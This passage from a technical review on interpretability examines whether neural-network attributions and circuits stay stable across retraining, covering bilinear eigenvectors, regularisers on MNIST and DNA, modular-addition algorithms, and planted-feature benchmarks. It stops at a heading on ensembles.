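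Variation between random seeds matters more than variation in the search to a scientist who uses a model to learn about the world. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease. The model's circuits should not count as a definitive account of the disease unless they recur when the model is retrained from several random seeds.

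## Small networks whose weights can be read directly

For some small networks, the weights are enough to calculate what the network computes, without example inputs or random sampling. Any difference between the interpretations of two such networks therefore comes from the networks themselves.

### Bilinear layers and their eigenvectors

A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of the same input. Hidden unit $a$ has two sets of incoming weights, $w_a$ and $v_a$, and computes $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$, with no ReLU or other activation function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to turn such a layer into a list of patterns. If an output adds up the hidden units with weights $u_a$, then

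$$f(x)=\sum_a u_a(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)=x^{\top}Qx,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\sum_a u_a\,(w_av_a^{\top}+v_aw_a^{\top}).$$

The entry $Q_{ij}$ gives the strength with which inputs $i$ and $j$ act together. $Q$ is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ of length 1, and

$$f(x)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern the output responds to, and its eigenvalue gives the strength and sign of the response. The match between input and pattern is squared, so an input that matches the pattern's negative has the same effect as one that matches the pattern.

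Take a single hidden unit with $w=(3,1)$, $v=(1,3)$ and output weight 1. Its output is $(3x_1+x_2)(x_1+3x_2)=3x_1^2+10x_1x_2+3x_2^2$, so

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}3&5\\5&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 8 and −2, with eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, so the output equals $4(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2$. The input (1, 1) gives 16 and the input (1, −1) gives −4.

A second network might have two hidden units, one that squares $2x_1+2x_2$ and one that squares $x_1-x_2$, with output weights 1 and −1. Its weights look quite different, but $Q$ is the same because it describes the function and not how the hidden units compute it. Researchers can therefore compare runs without matching hidden units, as long as they ignore the sign of each eigenvector, which is arbitrary. For the same reason, XOR has only one possible $Q$ in a bilinear layer without biases, the one that gives $(x_1-x_2)^2$,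 whereas the small XOR network described earlier contained 85 perfect circuits.

Eigenvectors can still be unstable when two eigenvalues are close. Compare

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1.005&0.005\\0.005&1.005\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two matrices can both have eigenvalues 1.01 and 1, and outputs that differ by less than 1% for every input, but have different eigenvectors. If the eigenvectors of the first lie along the axes and those of the second along the diagonals, the cosine similarity between matching eigenvectors is only 0.71. Two training runs that produced these matrices would give eigenvectors that span the same plane but point in different directions within it.

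### Handwritten digits under different regularisers

Pearce and colleagues trained shallow bilinear networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They computed $Q$ for each digit's score and drew the eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors responded to the top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors were harder to read, but one responded to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has a horizontal stroke.

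Without regularisation, the eigenvectors had large values at outlying pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues built a mask from the eigenvectors, restricted it to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images, and added it to the digits. The network then made more of the mistakes the mask was designed to cause than it did with a randomly shuffled mask. The network therefore did use those pixels, and the edge patterns were faithful to the model, although they contain little information about the shapes of digits.

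Pearce and colleagues then tried a range of regularisers and changes to the training images:

| Change to training | Effect on the eigenvectors |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the input | digit-like patterns, and the best balance with accuracy |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (random black or white pixels) | less interpretable than with Gaussian noise, and lower accuracy |
| Perlin noise (smooth random patches) | worst of the three; edge patterns remained |
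| Gaussian noise on the activations | no measurable effect |
| Dropout, even above 50% | no apparent effect; edge patterns remained |
| Weight decay | little change, but many small eigenvalues fell to about zero |
| Shifted images | smoother edge patterns, and the same stroke at several positions |
| Rotated or blurred images | broader or smoother strokes; edge patterns remained |

They judged most of this by eye, and the data may not support what looks like a digit to a person. But the effect of input noise fits the theory. In a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ multiplies the weight of an input with variance $s^2$ by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, a central pixel with variance 0.2 keeps 95% of its weight, and an edge pixel with variance 0.001 keeps 9%.

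Weight decay would do the same in that linear model, so something else must explain why it did not remove the edge patterns. The explanation may be the optimiser. Pearce and colleagues used AdamW, which enlarges the updates to weights with small gradients. Pixels that are rarely active produce small gradients, so this rescaling offsets much of their disadvantage.

### Whether noise leaves fewer patterns or more

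Pearce and colleagues contradict themselves about how noise affects the number of important patterns. In the main text they write that more input noise gives a lower-rank spectrum, meaning fewer important eigenvalues, and refer to an appendix for the evidence. In that appendix they report that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and that weight decay reduces it. They count them with

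$$\frac{\big(\sum_i|\lambda_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when $n$ eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero.

The appendix is probably right, because it contains the measurement and because a short calculation points the same way. When Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ reaches the input, the variance of the output is exactly

$$4\sigma^2\lVert Qx\rVert^2+2\sigma^4\sum_i\lambda_i^2.$$

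The second term penalises squared eigenvalues. Two patterns with eigenvalue 1 are together penalised half as much as one pattern with eigenvalue 2, so noise favours spreading a response over several patterns.

Weight decay acts on $w_a$ and $v_a$ separately. If the output weights are fixed at 1 or −1, the minimum of $\tfrac12\sum_a(\lVert w_a\rVert^2+\lVert v_a\rVert^2)$ over all weights that produce a given $Q$ is $\sum_i|\lambda_i|$. In the example with eigenvalues 8 and −2, both networks reach this minimum of 10. A penalty on $|\lambda_i|$ pulls equally on small and large eigenvalues, so it reduces the small ones to zero, whereas the pull from a penalty on $\lambda_i^2$ weakens as the eigenvalue shrinks. This is only a guide to how the digit networks behave, because they have other layers and a different optimiser.

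Weight decay is therefore the better choice for an analyst who wants a short list of patterns, while noise is useful for cleaning up the patterns themselves. But noise may also make individual eigenvectors less reproducible, even as each one looks more like a digit. This would happen if noise made several eigenvalues similar in size, because their eigenvectors would then be easier to rotate.

### Agreement between runs, and a known rule

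Pearce and colleagues trained five networks of each size and compared eigenvectors of the same rank. The top eigenvectors had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, with higher similarities in larger networks. Two random patterns of 784 pixels would have an absolute similarity of about 0.03, although any two digit-like images are more similar than that.

These figures probably describe regularised networks, since the standard settings included input noise and weight decay. Pearce and colleagues do not report agreement between runs without noise, so the experiment cannot show that noise made the interpretations more stable. The edge patterns might even match well across unregularised networks, because every run trains on the same few unusual images.

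One experiment had a known answer, a labelling rule from a 2023 interpretability challenge. The rule labelled an image true if it closely resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative, and false otherwise. A bilinear network trained on these labels consistently had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target image. Two weaker eigenvectors reflected overfitting to the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation. Earlier solvers of the challenge needed the dataset and a hint, but they worked on a different architecture, to which the eigenvector method does not apply.

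This is evidence of recovery, but the rule suits the method unusually well. A single squared pattern responds equally to an image and its negative, so one eigenvector can express the whole rule. The network also needed biases to learn the threshold between true and false. Without them, it fitted quadratic regularities that did not generalise well.

### Noise inside the network, and sparse features

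Some months earlier, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) had reported in *Weight-based Decomposition* that adding Gaussian noise to the input of every layer, including the first, removed the edge patterns and raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. The later finding that noise on the activations had no measurable effect suggests that these improvements came mostly from the noise on the image.

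Another possible explanation is that the noise in the earlier study grew in proportion to the activations. When noise has a fixed size, a network can reduce its effect by enlarging the weights in front of it, which makes the signal larger relative to the noise. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* when they injected noise only into deeper layers. If the later digit experiments used fixed noise, their networks could have done the same. The earlier result is therefore no evidence that noise between layers helps, and the later one does not rule it out. Testing proportional noise on the hidden layer alone would settle the question.

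The two digit papers also report different effects of weight decay. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, it removed fine speckle from the eigenvectors with some loss of accuracy, while in the later paper it hardly changed them. Its effect on small eigenvalues is better established than its effect on the patterns in the eigenvectors.

Pearce and colleagues took the idea of training with noise from Bricken and colleagues, who propose a mechanism by which noise makes features clearer. Bricken and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units to reconstruct clean images from noisy copies. With more noise, fewer units responded to each image, and many units became detectors of edges or small spots. An explicit penalty on the network's derivatives, in theory equivalent to training with small amounts of noise, produced neither result.

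Suppose the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 1 to a unit's summed input. If the sum lies 3 below the ReLU threshold, the noise almost never switches the unit on and raises the average output by only 0.0004. If the sum is at the threshold, the noise raises the average by 0.40. Far above the threshold, all the noise passes through. Training therefore favours units that stay well below the threshold for most images and rise well above it for a few. Units with similar weights also receive similar noise, so their errors add up, and training therefore also favours units that respond to different features.

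This explanation requires an activation function with a threshold. Bricken and colleagues found sparse responses with ReLU and two similar activation functions, but not with sigmoid or tanh. A bilinear layer also has no threshold, so the explanation as it stands cannot account for the digit-like eigenvectors. The penalty on output variance is a better candidate for explaining them.

Bricken and colleagues repeated their main experiment with three seeds, and the fraction of active units was almost identical each time. They did not compare the features, which can differ between two networks even when their responses are equally sparse.

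### Modular addition

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number $P$. On a clock, where $P=12$, three hours after ten is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 30% of all pairs of numbers for $P=113$. The networks soon fitted the training pairs perfectly, but they needed about 10,000 passes through the data before they could add the other pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

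Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/P$, for a few whole numbers $k$ called frequencies. It combines the angles of $a$ and $b$ with the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of the terms

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{P},$$

one for each frequency. Every term equals 1 at the correct answer, and at other answers the terms largely cancel. The network they studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of them from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

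The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 it built the circular method, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose. This took longer with weaker decay and did not happen without decay or another regulariser. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that, on a large enough dataset, decay favours a general method because it produces the same scores with smaller weights than memorisation does.

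The time to generalise should be roughly inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, but *Omnigrok* (2022) reports that very strong decay disrupted training and that networks with very weak decay generalised sooner than predicted. Someone who interpreted the network as soon as it fitted the training data would describe a memorising network. Test accuracy would reveal this problem, but not the one in the example of the two identical inputs.

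Test accuracy cannot explain the choice of frequencies, however. Doubling every number modulo 113 keeps correct sums correct, but a network that uses frequency 14 on the doubled numbers uses frequency 28 on the original ones. Because 113 is prime, some multiplication turns any frequency into any other. The task therefore favours none of them, and the choice presumably depends on the random initial weights and on which pairs are in the training set. An account of the method as addition on circles can hold across runs even though the specific frequencies may differ.

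### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that even the method a network uses could change with its settings. They trained transformers on the same task with $P=59$ and described two algorithms, both of which begin by representing the numbers as points on a circle.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8 o'clock, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which lies on every such line. The pizza algorithm is therefore least reliable for numbers on opposite sides of the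 circle, and networks use several circles, which compensates for this.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. In a pizza network, the score's gradients with respect to the two inputs should be nearly the same, and the correct answer's score should depend on the distance between the inputs.

| Network | Similarity of the two gradients | Independence of score from distance |
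|---|---|---|
| Constant attention ("pizza") | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Learned attention ("clock") | 0.33 | 0.85 |

They then varied a setting that mixes constant attention with learned attention. The learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to make the change. All the networks in this comparison reached 100% validation accuracy, so accuracy could not show which algorithm a network used.

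Two papers from 2025 dispute the distinction. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both kinds of network as using an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves only one.

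Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined hundreds of trained networks and analysed all the neurons with the same frequency as a group. In the first layer after attention, each neuron's summed input was close to

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi_L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi_R),$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers and $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are shifts that the network learns. If the two shifts are equal for every neuron, the group's responses form a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm requires. Networks of both kinds learned nearly equal shifts. Even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in such a group.

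The distributions of the neurons' strongest responses still differed slightly but significantly between the two designs. The gradient measure also still separated the designs fairly well on average, although individual networks overlapped. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a different learning rate and weight decay for each design, so attention may not account for all of the remaining difference.

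The newer evidence makes it unlikely that the designs learn unrelated algorithms, but it does not show that the algorithms are identical. Two networks can share a geometry in one layer and still differ in how their outputs respond to the inputs, so anyone claiming that an interpretation is stable has to specify the level of description.

### How far the results carry over

The ranking of regularisers on digits may not carry over to other images. The nearly empty border of MNIST images creates an obvious defect that input noise can repair, and photographs have no such border. When Bricken and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on noisy photographs and then removed the noise, its validation accuracy was about 62%, compared with 82% for a network trained without noise. Their transformers and fully connected networks showed no such loss, except transformers at the highest noise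 level.

Null results are also hard to generalise. Dropout had no visible effect in the shallow digit networks, but it made Mehrer and colleagues' deeper image classifiers more alike. Pearce and colleagues suspect that noise on the activations failed because their networks were so shallow.

Depth can change the solution even when the task stays the same. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition, and by their strict criterion only 34% of the successful one-layer models arranged the numbers in a circle. The share was 6% to 12% for transformers with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and they left most of those solutions unexplained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, describes the circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

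Bilinear layers could be used in larger models without much more training. In a small language model, a standard alternative reached the same loss with 6% less training. But the eigenvector method has to start from a meaningful output direction. A digit classifier has one for each digit. Inside a deep language model, Pearce and colleagues had to take the directions from sparse autoencoders, whose features change with the random seed.

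The results also depended on the quality of the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues approximated each feature's activity with two eigenvectors. Training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation between the approximation and the true activity from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

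## Tests on data with a known answer

The digit challenge had a hidden labelling rule, so Pearce and colleagues could check whether their eigenvectors revealed it. A planted-feature test uses the same idea to compare training methods. The researcher generates artificial inputs, decides which features determine the label, and fills the rest of each input with uninformative material. The researcher then trains networks on the task with different regularisers and scores how well their attributions identify the planted features.

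One common score is precision at k, the share of the k highest-ranked features that the researcher planted, where k is the total number planted. Another is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen planted feature has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

These scores measure recovery, but high scores also guarantee some stability across retraining. If two runs have precisions $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the same inputs, their top-k lists share at least $p_1+p_2-1$ of their entries. Two runs with a precision of 0.95 therefore share at least 90% of their entries, while two runs with a precision of 0.5 may share none.

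### Planted motifs in artificial DNA

In *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics*, Koo, Qian and colleagues (2019) trained networks to distinguish artificial DNA sequences containing "core" motifs from sequences containing background motifs. LocalNet was shallow and designed to learn whole motifs in its first layer. DistNet was deeper and could assemble a motif from parts over several layers. Deeper networks classified held-out sequences better, but their attributions showed the planted motifs less clearly.

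Koo and colleagues then tried regularisation, random noise in the training data, and adversarial training. All three improved the attributions significantly, especially on smaller datasets. This makes sense because a small dataset leaves more of the function undetermined, which gives the regulariser more influence. Some of the improvement may have come from reducing the gradient component that no real sequence can test. The correction by Majdandzic and colleagues now removes that component without retraining.

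The effect of depth is less clear in later work. Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, generated 20,000 sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs from a small core set, and negative ones contained motifs from a pool of 100 others. With most activation functions, the shallow network's attributions had a slightly higher AUROC. But the deep network's attributions had a slightly higher area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to how many of the highest-ranked positions are correct.

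The activation function in the first layer mattered more. A ReLU passes on background noise in proportion to its size, and later layers can learn to cancel it. An exponential function amplifies noise so much that later layers can't easily cancel it, so the first layer has to suppress it. With exponential units, an average of about 95% of the deep network's first-layer filters matched a planted motif across ten runs from different random starts. Most other activation functions produced few matches in deep networks. Exponential units also gave better attributions with all four attribution methods that Koo and Ploenzke tested, at similar predictive accuracy.

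One of Koo and Ploenzke's side experiments suggests that the effect of an L2 penalty depends on the rest of the network. Filters with a logarithmic activation function did not resemble motifs until they added a strong L2 penalty. The same penalty did much less for ReLU filters, although the networks predicted about equally well.

*Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* (Labelson, Tripathy and Koo, 2021) compared regularisers on artificial DNA and found that better generalisation did not imply better gradient maps. Unlike the 2019 study, it found no clear trade-off between the two either. With appropriate tuning, conventional regularisers could do well on both, about as well as manifold mixup, a more elaborate method that trains on blends of two examples' hidden features and labels. However, real DNA has no planted motifs to tune against. Labelson and colleagues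 conclude that test performance is not enough for choosing a model to interpret. *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* proposes also using the consistency of a model's attributions.

### Adversarial training as a regulariser

Adversarial training replaces each training input with the nearby input that does the most harm. It looks for weights that minimise

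$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. For small $\epsilon$, the worst change raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the size of the loss's input gradient. Like input noise, adversarial training therefore penalises steep functions. But random noise mostly points in harmless directions. With 784 inputs, the component of a random change along the gradient is typically about 1/28 of its length, whereas an adversarial change of the same length can point straight along it.

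Retraining stability also depends on how the size of $\delta$ is measured. In the example of two identical inputs, a limit on the Euclidean length of $\delta$ penalises the Euclidean length of the weight vector. This length is 1.73 for (1.7, 0.3) and 1.41 for (1, 1), so training favours the even split. A separate limit on each component of $\delta$ penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 in both cases. Adversarial training with separate limits can therefore make a network more robust while the ranking of the two inputs still depends on the seed.

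*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) describes a planted task in which adversarial training clearly improved attributions. One half of each image contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other half contained a square patch that was the same for both classes. The digit appeared at the top or bottom at random. Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% test accuracy, and blanking out the patch almost never changed a prediction. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the patch, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

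When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the original problem feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the signal appears in other images.

Shah and colleagues reproduced leakage in a simpler task with ten inputs. One of the first five inputs, the signal, is +1 or −1, which is also the label, and all the others are zero. The sum of the first five inputs classifies every example correctly, but its gradient is the same at all five positions. An adversary who may change each input by 0.35 can shift the sum by 1.75 and reverse the answer. A network that ignores inputs smaller than 0.5 in absolute value withstands this attack, because the signal's absolute value remains at least 0.65 and the other inputs reach at most 0.35. Its gradient is also zero at the empty positions.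 This is consistent with their results, in which the standard networks weighted all five positions equally and the networks trained against that attack picked out the signal.

Gaussian noise has a weaker effect on the same task. If the inputs carry noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible classifier has the logit

$$\ln\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{x_j/\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{-x_j/\sigma^2}}.$$

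For a clean example and $\sigma=0.5$, the gradient is 3.7 at the signal and 1.1 at each of the other four positions, so noise reduces the leakage but does not eliminate it. With only two possible positions, the gradient would be equal at both, and noise would not help.

Shah and colleagues also tested photographs, where nobody knows the right answer. They ranked the pixels of each image by gradient size, then trained new networks on images that kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. For standard networks on CIFAR-10, the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful than the highest-ranked when the images kept fewer than 40% of pixels. Adversarially trained networks did not have this problem. Both kinds of network used weight decay of 0.0005 by default, the strength that gave the best accuracy in Dombrowski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. That amount of decay evidently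 does not prevent the problem in standard networks.

### Noise, decay and dropout on one planted task

*Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful* (Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues, 2023) compared weight decay, dropout, Gaussian input noise and adversarial training on artificial proteins, each a chain of 40 amino acids. A protein was in the positive class if it contained a run of at least six amino acids from a chosen set. Every protein also contained a distractor, a stretch in which amino acids from that set alternated with others. Since the distractor was always present, it carried no information about the class.

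For each regulariser, Adebayo and colleagues tried three strengths and kept the strongest that still gave perfect test accuracy. They also required that removing the distractor leave the network's performance unchanged. The table shows precision at k for a convolutional network on three versions of the task that use different sets of amino acids. Each figure is an average over five trained networks and 50 test proteins.

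| Training | Gradient, helix task | Gradient, turn task | Gradient, sheet task | Integrated gradients, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Dropout | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Weight decay | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Gaussian input noise | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Adversarial training | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Noise roughly doubled the precision of the gradient, while weight decay and dropout made little difference. All the networks predicted perfectly, so cross-validated accuracy gave no reason to choose noise. The attribution method mattered about as much as the training. Integrated gradients scored above 0.8 even without regularisation, perhaps because they compare the input with a baseline.

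The precision scores limit how much the five networks' attributions could have differed, although Adebayo and colleagues did not compare the networks with one another. Two adversarially trained networks must share at least 98% of their top-k features on average, and two noise-trained networks about 60%. The guaranteed overlap for weight decay is at most 4%, but the actual overlap could be much higher.

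The exact figures need some caution, because the scores for two strengths of noise are identical in all but one cell, and those for two strengths of adversarial training are identical in every cell. The paper also reports a score of 0.41 to 0.45 for the gradient of an unregularised network in one place and 0.12 elsewhere. With dropout or weight decay, SmoothGrad's score on the helix task rose from 0.44 to about 0.85, which does not fit the general conclusion. Still, the ranking agrees with what Pearce and colleagues saw in their digit networks, where input noise made the patterns cleaner and weight decay and dropout did not. Both studies used AdamW, so neither shows how weight decay would perform with plain gradient descent.

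Adebayo and colleagues then trained networks on 36,000 real variants of an antibody to predict whether each would bind to another protein. Aligned protein sequences contain gap symbols, which keep corresponding parts in the same columns and should not affect binding. The gradients of an unregularised network gave these gaps considerable weight, but the gradients of networks trained with noise or with adversarial training did not. The evidence is mainly example maps.

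### Artificial and real brain scans

In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) planted known patterns in artificial brain scans to test fMRI decoding, in which a network works out from a scan which task a person was performing. The scans belong to three classes, A, B and C. Some regions are active in only one class, some in two and some in all three.

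The correct attribution map for a class is its activity pattern minus the average pattern of the three classes. If active regions have the value 1, the map for class A is:

- +2/3 in the region active only in A
- +1/3 in a region shared by A and one other class
- 0 in regions active in all three
- −1/3 in a region active only in B or only in C
- −2/3 in the region shared by B and C

The score is the correlation between this map and the network's attribution. In a harder version, the regions also shift position from person to person.

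Attribution methods varied widely in quality even when the models predicted about equally well. Adversarial training improved the attribution maps of both linear and nonlinear models. In a 2020 version of the study, McClure and colleagues also included networks trained with random noise, and reported that their adversarial method gave better maps than the alternatives.

McClure and colleagues repeated the comparison on real scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. Some linear models had produced good maps of the artificial scans, but deep networks produced better maps of the real ones, so models may rank differently on real data than on artificial data. But the evidence from real scans is less direct, because the researchers had to estimate the "correct" maps from the participants' own brain activity.

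### Penalising noisy attributions directly

Weight decay and noise change attributions only indirectly, but the loss can also include the attributions themselves. Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) took this approach in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*. DNA motifs are usually 6 to 20 letters long, so they reasoned that a good attribution should rise and fall over whole motifs rather than change sharply from letter to letter.

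During training, they compute the attribution along each sequence and decompose it into waves with a Fourier transform. If $m_i$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $i$, the penalty is

$$1-\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for waves slow enough to trace a motif and smaller for faster ones. The penalty is zero when all the variation is slow, whatever the number or position of the motifs. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of this penalty. Tseng and colleagues apply the penalty to input gradients to save time, but they evaluate the trained networks with DeepSHAP, a different attribution method, so the test does not just measure what training optimised.

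In artificial sequences with planted motifs for SPI1, a protein that binds DNA, the penalty raised the share of attribution that fell on the motifs from 22% to 66%. Tseng and colleagues also used real data to measure how similar attributions were across networks with different random starts. Their measure was a version of the Jaccard index for continuous scores, and it can exceed 1. Each table cell gives the similarity without the penalty, then with it. Binary models predict whether a protein binds or the DNA is accessible, and profile models predict the strength of the experimental signal at every letter of the DNA sequence.

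| Dataset | Binary models | Profile models |
|---|---|---|
| SPI1 | 95.6 → 134.3 | 332.9 → 405.6 |
| GATA2 | 105.8 → 140.5 | 369.1 → 390.5 |
| Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 | 107.0 → 129.0 | 216.7 → 246.5 |
| K562 cells | 121.1 → 197.5 | 210.2 → 236.0 |

Attributions became more stable across retraining in every case, by 21–63% for binary models and 6–22% for profile models. Part of this improvement may be automatic, since two attributions have fewer ways to differ once rapid variation is removed. But the penalty also moved attributions towards binding sites that separate experiments had located. In profile models for Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2, the share of attribution at those sites rose from 69% to 79%. Binary models also predicted slightly better with the penalty.

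An L2 penalty improved the SPI1 models' predictions more than the Fourier penalty did, but made their attributions slightly worse. The area under the precision–recall curve for finding binding regions was 0.595 without regularisation, 0.585 with L2 and 0.616 with the Fourier penalty. Tseng and colleagues call the damage from L2 severe, but on this measure it is about half the size of the gain from their Fourier penalty.

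Tseng and colleagues also tested two older attribution penalties, one for smoothness and one for sparsity. At the initial penalty strengths, models trained with these found binding regions about as well as models trained with the Fourier penalty, but predicted worse. When the researchers tuned the strengths for prediction, using validation loss, the scores for finding binding regions fell from 0.616 to 0.601 and from 0.619 to 0.597.

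*A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) still describes importance scores as potentially unstable and unreliable, and goes further than earlier work by building motifs into the network's first-layer filters.

### Regularisers and faithfulness in time series

*Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) gives a less favourable picture of regularisation. It tests dropout and L1 and L2 penalties on networks that classify or segment time series, and reports unintended effects on faithfulness.

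This is consistent with the planted tests because Löffler and colleagues use a different measure, a deletion test that replaces inputs with their average values and scores how much the network's confidence falls. The score also depends on the network's own behaviour, so it can drop even when the attribution is exactly right. In the earlier example of two identical inputs, both equal to 1, replacing the top-ranked input with its average of zero lowers the output by 1.7 in a network with weights (1.7, 0.3), but only by 1 in an L2-regularised network with weights (1, 1). The gradient is exactly right for both networks, but the regularised one scores lower because it relies less on its top-ranked input.

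Löffler and colleagues also score five other properties and find almost no correlation between any two of the six. One of them, which they call stability, is whether a network highlights similar features in all examples of a class, and it does not involve retraining.

### Whether planted signals resemble real ones

A regulariser can do well on data with a planted signal because its assumptions match how the data were generated. The Fourier penalty assumes that important letters come in runs, and the SPI1 test plants them in runs. If isolated letters determined the label, the same penalty would make the attribution less accurate.

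Tseng and colleagues show how such an assumption can override the data. They made the letters G and C slightly more common in the background of positive sequences, so the background did help predict the label. Networks trained with the Fourier penalty relied on it less. This suits a biologist looking for motifs but would mislead someone asking which properties of the sequence predict binding.

Input noise has a similar bias towards strong signals, because it shrinks the weights of features that vary little, such as the edge pixels of the digit images. Planted motifs and runs of amino acids are strong signals that almost completely determine the class. Many real effects are weak, and noise could erase them in every run, making the interpretation stable but incomplete. Adding weak planted features to the protein task would show how quickly noise erases them.

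The scoring can also penalise a correct attribution. A given six-letter pattern appears by chance in about 5% of random 200-letter sequences. A network that responds to it there is not making a mistake, but the scoring counts that position as background. In Koo and Ploenzke's task, a network may need only three of the five motifs in a sequence, and a faithful attribution would then miss the other two. Suppressors, which Haufe and colleagues describe as features useful only for cancelling interference, cause the same problem. A region that is active in all three classes of artificial scan should get a score of zero, but a network could use it to remove noise that the region shares with an informative one.

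More realistic simulated data would help with some of these problems. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) argue this for DNA sequences in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*. *inMOTIFin* (2025), which presents a program for simulating DNA sequences, still treats real sequences as the ultimate test, even though the right answers for them are not fully known.

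Two planted tests focus on attribution methods rather than regularisers. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and assumes that a network trained to name the shapes relies only on them. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables of numbers in which most columns are pure noise, and applies every attribution method to the same network, trained without dropout. In two of its benchmarks, multiplying the gradient by the input assigned 30% and 54% of the total attribution to the noise columns, although the networks classified at least 84% of test cases correctly.

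## Ensembles and other ways of combining training runs

Researchers who can afford several training runs don't have to pick one of them to interpret. They can combine the runs in four ways:

- average the networks' predictions and explain the averaged prediction;
- explain each network separately and average the attributions;
- average the networks' weights and explain the single network that results;
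- average over checkpoints, the saved states of one network at different times in a single run.

### When the four operations agree

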